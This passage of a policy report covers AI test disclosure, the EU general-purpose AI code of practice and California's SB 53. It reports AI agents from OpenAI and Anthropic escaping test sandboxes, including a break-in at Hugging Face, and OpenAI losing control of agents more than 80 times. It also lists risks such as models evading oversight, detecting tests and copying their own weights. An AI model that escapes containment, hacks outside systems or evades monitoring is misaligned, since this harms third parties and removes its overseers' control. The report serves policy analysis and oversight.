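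Alder's quiz could support the first argument if the card gave the earlier model's score. It would support the second only if experts think a lack of factual knowledge is the main obstacle for novices. If the main obstacle is a lack of skill with laboratory equipment, a low score on written questions is weak evidence of safety.

### What is unsafe to publish

The main argument against full disclosure, which also appears in the British list of 2023, is that a detailed report could help an attacker. Test questions about making a pathogen, with correct answers, amount to instructions. Others can use an account of how testers got past a model's safeguards to do the same. ISED accepts both points and adds that developers may train later models on published questions, deliberately or not. Those models would then score well without having gained the ability the test was meant to measure.

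It recommends openness by default, with the level of detail adjusted to the audience, as in the British list. The public would learn what the test measured, how the evaluators built and checked it, and how uncertain the result is, perhaps with a few invented sample questions. Governments and other trusted bodies could receive more sensitive material, and developers would get the full details of any weakness so they could fix it. NIST likewise allows a company to share some details only with national security authorities.

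This is a good reason for Alder to withhold its questions, but it hardly justifies the gaps in its system card. None of the missing facts listed in the table would help anyone make a virus. The elicitation details are the most sensitive, since the prompts themselves might be dangerous, but Alder could disclose that its staff spent 200 hours improving the prompts on a version of the model without safeguards.

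When test questions are kept secret, even better reporting can't show readers whether the questions are any good, so someone independent has to check them. In the United States, developers can choose whether to show the questions to CAISI. Signatories of the EU code must send the AI Office a Model Report, most of which stays confidential.

Protecting a test from contamination may require more secrecy than protecting the public does. If a developer can use a few published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training, withholding a small part of the test achieves little. ISED concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the questions, but reports that evaluators still disagree about how much. It suggests that impartial outside organisations, including the Network's members, should keep the private questions and run the tests.

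## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give a regulator much of the detail about their tests that they withhold from the public. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 as one way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

### What the AI Act requires

The strictest duties apply to *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The Act defines these by their "high impact capabilities", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Their developers, which EU law calls providers, must test the models (including by attacking them), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duty to assess risks covers "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, as quoted in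 *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Act leaves it unclear what assessing and mitigating a systemic risk means in practice. The code explains this in its Safety and Security chapter, the only one that deals with systemic risk. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models.

CSET describes the main incentive to sign as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company following the code is complying with the Act. But according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory therefore has a good defence, but regulators could still find it in breach of the Act.

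The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### How the experts wrote it

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Nine of the experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Safety and Security chapter over nine months.

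The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, while the final text has ten. The lower count doesn't prove that the duties became weaker, because drafters can merge commitments. The third draft also dropped key performance indicators, which are measurable targets, and the chairs tightened the reporting commitments instead. This change mattered more to outsiders, because the extra reporting goes to the regulator and they have fewer fixed numbers to check.

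Developers, civil society groups and independent experts commented on the drafts. The chairs and vice-chairs acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They do not attribute any change to a particular group, so it is hard to tell how much company lobbying influenced the code.

One dispute in the negotiations is better documented. Some participants wanted "systemic risk" to mean mainly extreme dangers, while others wanted equal attention to harms such as discrimination. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise. The code names five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, from which a company must work out which ones its model poses. It then specifies four risks that every signatory has to assess:

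- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:* the model makes attacks or accidents easier or worse.
- *Loss of control:* people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence:* the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
- *Harmful manipulation:* the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

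The compromise favoured the first camp, since fundamental rights appear in the mandatory list only briefly, under manipulation.

The list partly follows companies' existing practice on biological weapons and cyberattacks, but goes beyond most of their frameworks on loss of control and manipulation. The drafters also listed 14 capabilities that could create systemic risks if models had them, including recognising when they are being tested, evading human oversight and automating AI research. Where the data are too poor for a full assessment, the code invokes the precautionary principle, under which companies should take account of where research is heading.

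### Deciding whether to go ahead

The first four commitments cover the decision to develop, release or use a model.

A signatory first writes a safety framework, which must explain when the company will run quick tests during development, which levels of risk it recognises, what safeguards each level requires and who is responsible. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level reached so far. At least once a year after release, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and record any failure to follow it. The Seoul commitments do not require companies to look for their own breaches.

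The company then identifies the model's risks and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm. For each risk, it tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and keeps monitoring after release. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

The code's rules for testing are much more specific than those in the earlier pledges. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests, so the two days that the hypothetical company Alder gave its testers would be hard to justify.

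The code requires outside testing, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified tester. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The code also defines an "independent" tester as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The White House agreement of 2026 does not define the term.

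Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its risk levels must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company also needs a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

Like the Seoul commitments, this rule makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic has signed the code, but its own promise about pausing is weaker. It can keep to both only if it judges the risk acceptable whenever it continues.

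The company still chooses the limit, but it must justify its choice to a regulator. *Global AI Governance Overview* argues that the code gives too little guidance on turning requirements such as measurable risk levels into a working system.

### Safeguards, security and responsibility

The code requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attack. It gives examples, including filters, training a model to refuse and limiting access to vetted users, but companies can choose others. Many of these duties contain the word "appropriate", which SaferAI's researchers criticised in company frameworks. The code defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, so a company can still argue about what is necessary but can't treat the duty as optional.

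The security commitment requires companies to defend against at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Companies must also guard against insiders, including senior managers, researchers and AI models that try to copy their own weights. The listed defences include isolated test environments. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard seems narrower than the code because it leaves out sophisticated insiders.

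A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little. It also means that advances in open-weight models can end a company's duty to protect an older model.

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A company can comply by having a board committee oversee the risk, the executives who run research or products manage it, a separate executive such as a chief risk officer monitor how they manage it, and an internal auditor check that the whole arrangement works. The chief risk officer must not also run the business that creates the risk. This arrangement would be a substantial change for companies whose frameworks have no role for internal auditors.

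The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets this commitment. It focuses on the division of roles, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. A checklist makes a missing role easier to notice, but a company could fill every role on paper without giving the people in them any influence.

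### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a *Model Report* for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In it, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes all relevant test results, how testers drew out the model's abilities, comparisons with human performance where these exist, and at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

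This material would make it much easier to judge Alder's claim that its model answered 83% of virology questions correctly, but the public has no right to see most of it.

| Information | What the AI Office gets | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text within five business days of internal approval | A summary, if necessary |
| Model Report | Full text by release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report | A summary of results and safeguards, if necessary |
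| Examples from tests | At least five per relevant test, and more on request | Nothing |
| Detailed model design | On request | Nothing |
| Serious incidents | Reports by fixed deadlines | Nothing |

The code requires a company to publish a summary only "if necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is similar to or safer than one it has already assessed. The code sets no format or publication date for the summaries, so it would not have settled the dispute over Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

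These rules make it hard for outsiders to compare companies. If one company publishes 200 pages and another publishes ten, the second may have done less work or removed more. Only the AI Office can compare the full reports. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, has asked for more guidance on what companies should publish, so that outsiders can evaluate the models too.

After release, signatories to the code must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. These rules may produce more useful public evidence than the companies' own summaries.

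### Incident reports

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

If one of Alder's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, Alder would have five days to report what happened, who was harmed and how it was responding. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident.

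The reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in an incident. A company with poor monitoring could therefore report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. To prevent this, the code requires signatories to look for incidents, including in police reports, news and social media.

### Who signed and who refused

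The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), which covered the first announcement, reported 26. The Commission does not explain the difference on its page.

The total number of signatories matters less than it seems to, because many are smaller companies that have little to do under the Safety and Security chapter. The chairs drafted that chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies in the world would have models with systemic risk.

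xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It considered the rules in the other two chapters harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It must therefore prove in another way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) records that Meta refused to sign any of the code, citing concerns about AI innovation in Europe. Meta had signed both White House pledges and the Seoul commitments, none of which was enforced by a regulator. But the Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code, so avoiding regulation can't be the whole explanation. A company may prefer arguing about what the law requires to accepting the code's detailed interpretation.

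The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list either. The American government objected to the code as well. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. He also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

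### How company documents compare with the code

The most detailed comparison, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, appeared one day after the final code but used the third draft. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure. For most measures, they found them from at least five companies.

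This is good evidence that the industry had already considered what the drafters asked for, but weak evidence that any one company met the code. The passages for each measure could come from five different companies, and a relevant passage may describe only part of what the measure requires. Stelling and colleagues state that their study does not indicate legal compliance.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares company frameworks with the final code's measures on decisions and responsibilities. It covers eight developers but lists frameworks for only five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

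Published frameworks can also conflict with the code. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, then signed the code, which makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must assess. This mismatch does not prove a breach, because OpenAI may assess manipulation elsewhere and describe this in its reports to the AI Office. A company's best-known safety document may therefore be a poor guide to its compliance.

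In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Readers can use such a statement to find the practices the company considers relevant, but not to determine whether they are good enough, since the company selects the evidence and judges it.

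### Testing the models instead

Researchers can test models directly instead of relying on incomplete documents. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks by the code's four mandatory risks and ran them on 18 models.

The researchers first gave each model the original item, but left the result out of the final score because the model might have seen the item in training. They then changed the wording, tone or framing, or asked the model to reconsider, while trying to keep the harmful request the same. Finally, they placed the request in a simulated workplace with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish a task. A higher score means safer behaviour.

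| Developer | Average score out of 100 | Position on the code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | Signed |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | Signed |
| xAI | 59.6 | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | Not signed |
| Google | 50.9 | Signed |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | Not signed |
| Meta | 33.9 | Refused |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | Not signed |
| Mistral | 17.9 | Signed |

The companies that signed the safety chapter score 54 on average and the others 43, but the two groups' scores overlap so much that signing is a weak predictor of how a company's models behave. Mistral signed the whole code and scores lowest, while Z.ai did not sign and scores above Google. Manipulation is the weakest of the four areas for the seven highest-scoring developers.

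The scores also depend on how one combines a model's responses. When the researchers counted only each model's worst response to an item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. The worst response matters because an attacker who can rephrase a request needs only one version to work.

A low score is not a breach of the code. A weak model that answers dangerous questions may do less harm than a powerful one that usually refuses. The dashboard lets users adjust for this by combining the safety score with a measure of capability. With equal weights, a model that scores 80 for safety gets a combined score of 63 if its capability score is 50, and 28 if its capability score is 90.

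Emmerson and colleagues warn that the dashboard doesn't measure legal compliance or cover every systemic risk. These limits may be hard to convey. Of 21 users surveyed, 20 felt they understood what the scores represented, but only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Until then, its supervision had been very cooperative, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have checked whether the rules applied to them and prepared their documents. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The code's chairs had requested one of these channels a year earlier.

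Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

That question had become urgent after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the office asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

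By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers question whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Both positions are reasonable. The Act's duty to assess risk expressly includes development, and the code's signatories recognise that risk assessment should begin before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law. If the exemption applies, a company could have breached the code without breaking the Act, and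 the EU would have little power over research and testing, one of the most dangerous stages of a model's lifecycle.

The Commission's critics want it to move faster. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for full enforcement in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal of models from the market. Almost five months had passed without formal proceedings since OpenAI disclosed its breach in July. However, the Commission had no enforcement powers until August, and a case that depends on an untested exemption needs careful preparation.

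Staffing may be a more lasting problem. When the code appeared, its chairs said the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but said constant deadlines left nobody to follow developments at the frontier. They contrasted this with Britain's AISI, which had hired leading experts by recruiting quickly and paying far more than usual, although it had no regulations to enforce.

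The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. It can also call on a panel of independent scientists, now chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led the 2023 review of companies' replies to the British government. In November, the office presented its own review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, so it now does some of the work the chairs found missing.

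The open letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as how much computing power they used and what their tests found. The most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. A Model Report gives officials far more detail than a system card gives the public, but officials can't tell from the report alone whether the company left out an alarming result.

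## California's frontier AI transparency law

Under California's law, unlike the EU code, a company writes and publishes its own safety rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

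### From a veto to SB 53

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He then asked a group of AI experts to propose a better approach. They published a draft of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in March 2025 and the final version in June.

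In a passage that Senator Scott Wiener quoted in support of his new bill, the experts wrote that evidence of two dangers had grown since the March draft: models helping novices with weapons of mass destruction, and people losing control of models. They relied partly on companies' reports about their own models, which they said revealed "concerning capability jumps". The state therefore depended on the companies for much of its evidence and had little means of checking it.

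The report proposed that companies design their own safety practices and disclose them for others to check, an approach it called "trust, but verify". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the report's priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Senator Scott Wiener added these ideas to SB 53 in July 2025, announcing the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A California State Assembly committee then added a requirement for capability thresholds. Trade groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, although a later Assembly analysis described it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

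### Which companies and risks the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to *frontier developers*, which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
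|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
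| Give staff an anonymous way to report dangers | No | Yes |
| Face penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The act's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up could train a frontier model, publish nothing about it and face no penalty under the act.

The law deals only with *catastrophic risk*, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An AI agent's theft of $900 million would fall below the threshold if nobody was hurt. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count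 as property damage.

### What a framework must address

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

1. Using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
2. Setting capability thresholds and testing whether a model has reached them
3. Choosing safeguards based on the results
4. Reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
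5. Using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report
7. Protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering
8. Finding and responding to critical safety incidents
9. Making sure that staff follow the framework
10. Managing risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight

The list covers more of a company's internal activity than most pledges do, since two of its topics concern internal use. But the company only has to describe its approach to each topic. Under the fifth, for example, it could say that it seldom uses outsiders.

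The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the Seoul commitments had also promised to publish changes and reasons, but those commitments included no deadline or penalty.

### An example of a release

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, had $2 billion in revenue last year. It trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and uses another 0.3 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. The law counts both, so the model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model.

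Alder's engineers use the model internally for four months. Alder doesn't have to publish a report on it yet, because under the law a model is deployed only when the company makes it available for outsiders to use. Sending it to outside testers doesn't count as deployment. On 1 March, Alder starts selling access.

| Public by 1 March | Not necessarily public |
|---|---|
| Alder's safety framework | Passages removed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety |
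| Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact Alder | The model's size and design |
| A summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The tests themselves and the detailed scores |
| How far outside evaluators were involved | Their names and their own report |
| Other steps Alder took to follow its framework | Records that show it took them |
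| | Its assessments of risk from the four months of internal use |

Alder can put all the release information in its system card, along with the required explanation of anything it has removed.

Alder's outside testers had only two days with an earlier version of the model. If the card describes their access accurately, Alder has met its duty on outside evaluators, however inadequate the test was. If the card says only that "independent experts examined the model", the state could argue that the statement is materially misleading. But somebody would first have to learn about the two days, and the testers' contract may prevent them from disclosing it.

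In April, Alder updates the model. The company needs a new report only if the model is "substantially modified", and Alder's own framework describes how the company decides that.

### Incidents the state hears about

The law's reporting deadlines, 15 days or 24 hours in an emergency, apply only to a *critical safety incident*. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
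- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

If a foreign spy copied all of Alder's weights, the act would not require Alder to report the theft unless somebody was hurt as a result. Only the fourth category can apply before any harm occurs.

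The reports can also contain little detail. The state's form needs to cover only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The developer may send more information later but doesn't have to. Signatories of the EU code, by contrast, must eventually send an analysis of the cause.

The definition did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, in which nobody was hurt. KQED reported that the act also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. That reading is debatable, because the exclusion covers only tests meant to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Even without the exclusion, the state would have had to show both deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

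Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the incident a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a model that quietly disabled monitoring inside the company that developed it.

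One objection is that such rules would protect OpenAI from competition. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said monitoring costs would burden smaller developers most, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned a year earlier that small companies often can't absorb compliance costs. California could avoid much of the problem by applying the new duty only to large developers, as it already does with the framework requirement.

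### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may be the most likely to notice when a company breaks its framework. The law forbids developers from silencing or punishing a *covered employee* who reports a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

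Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the reporting employee every month on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive that report.

However, the act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow definition to late amendments. If an engineer who maintains Alder's computers discovers that nobody is monitoring a dangerous model, and the lack of monitoring is illegal, California's general whistleblower statute protects a report about it. If it is dangerous but legal, the engineer may have no protection, while a member of the safety team would. The act doesn't protect either employee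 for disclosing the problem to a journalist.

### What companies have published since January 2026

Most of the large American developers already had frameworks and system cards when the law took effect. The Legislature gave as reasons for the law that the major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

Companies have continued to publish in much the same form. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy twice, and OpenAI has added its governance framework. Release reports are still system cards. In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February, OpenAI reported that it treated the model as "High" for both biology and cybersecurity but not for AI self-improvement. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the cybersecurity threshold.

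Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of these documents with the ten topics. METR compared twelve frameworks from before the law took effect and found that three had no capability thresholds, which gives a rough idea of what a new comparison might find. Any of those three companies that counts as a large frontier developer would have had to add thresholds by January. A new comparison would also have to judge quality, because a framework could cover all ten topics with a single sentence on each.

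### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex also led to the first prominent accusation under the law. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, and Fortune (2026) reported when the model launched that OpenAI's framework prohibited releasing such a model without safeguards in place.

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped some of the safeguards. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required them for any model with high cybersecurity risk. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore the law.

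OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had clarified this in the system card. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said he didn't find the wording ambiguous.

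The timing weakens OpenAI's defence. OpenAI could have fixed any real ambiguity in its framework before the launch, but instead explained its reading in a document released with the model. If that explanation materially changed the framework, rather than restating what it had always meant, OpenAI also had to publish a revised version and a justification within 30 days. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith wouldn't settle the matter, because it applies to misleading statements and not to breaking a framework.

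The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the launch appears to have followed. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented safeguards against misaligned models, this time for models it used internally.

The dispute shows that part of the law's approach can work. The Midas Project could spot the possible breach within days because it had both the framework and the system card. But the public still doesn't know whether the state agrees with the group, so other companies have learned little about how strictly they must read their own promises.

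### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and its testing practices. The suit does not appear to rely on SB 53. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, and the introduction doesn't mention SB 53.

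The state could still invoke SB 53 in the case. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" as well as unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so a breach of SB 53 might support a claim under that law. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would resemble a breach of SB 53 if those policies are in OpenAI's published framework.

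Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek only a fine, while the older laws offer other remedies. In this case, the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay back money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. Fines under the older laws are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state would have to prove 200 violations by both defendants to collect as much as SB 53 allows for one serious violation.

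The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 did not. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI then told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state says OpenAI still refuses to give details of all of them.

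None of these allegations has been tried in court. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

### Do the penalties reward vague frameworks?

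Critics worry that companies will write frameworks that are hard to violate if the state punishes violations. SaferAI found many phrases such as "may consider" in frameworks from before the law took effect. A company that replaces "may" with "will" now takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by keeping "may".

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports the worry only in part. OpenAI could defend itself because the wording was ambiguous, but the same ambiguity gave the Midas Project grounds for an accusation. OpenAI would have been safer if it had clearly stated that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. The law therefore seems to reward undemanding promises more than vague ones. For example, a promise to give outside testers at least one day with each model is precise and easy to keep, but almost worthless.

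The fines are probably too small to have much effect. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it, and far less for the leading developers. If a company sees a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is $100,000, probably less than the cost of delaying an important launch by a week. Lawsuits, bad publicity and questions from investors may matter more, but a company can also face these for breaking a voluntary promise.

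There is evidence that developers have weakened their safety promises, but not that the law caused this. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, months before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its main promise in February 2026, soon after the law took effect, but gave reasons other than the law. A better study would count the firm and optional promises in each framework before and after January 2026, and compare companies covered by the law with those that aren't.

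The law's one possible remedy for empty statements in a framework is its penalty for large developers that fail to publish a "compliant document". The state could argue that a framework with such statements on several topics does not comply, depending on how much detail the state expects.

### Choices the state still has to make

In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues highlight three early choices: how much detail to require, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort information about incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

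A strict reading of the ten topics would make frameworks easier to compare and harder to fill with empty phrases. But requiring the same thresholds and tests of every company would remove the flexibility that California sought by letting companies design their own practices. The state could instead let companies choose the content but require each framework to specify, for every threshold, what result would cross it, what the company would do and who would decide.

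**Coverage.** The revenue test can be slow to cover a fast-growing company. A start-up that earns $400 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028 and needs no framework until then, however capable its models are. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A threshold based on computing power lets companies tell in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because companies rarely let them measure how much was used.

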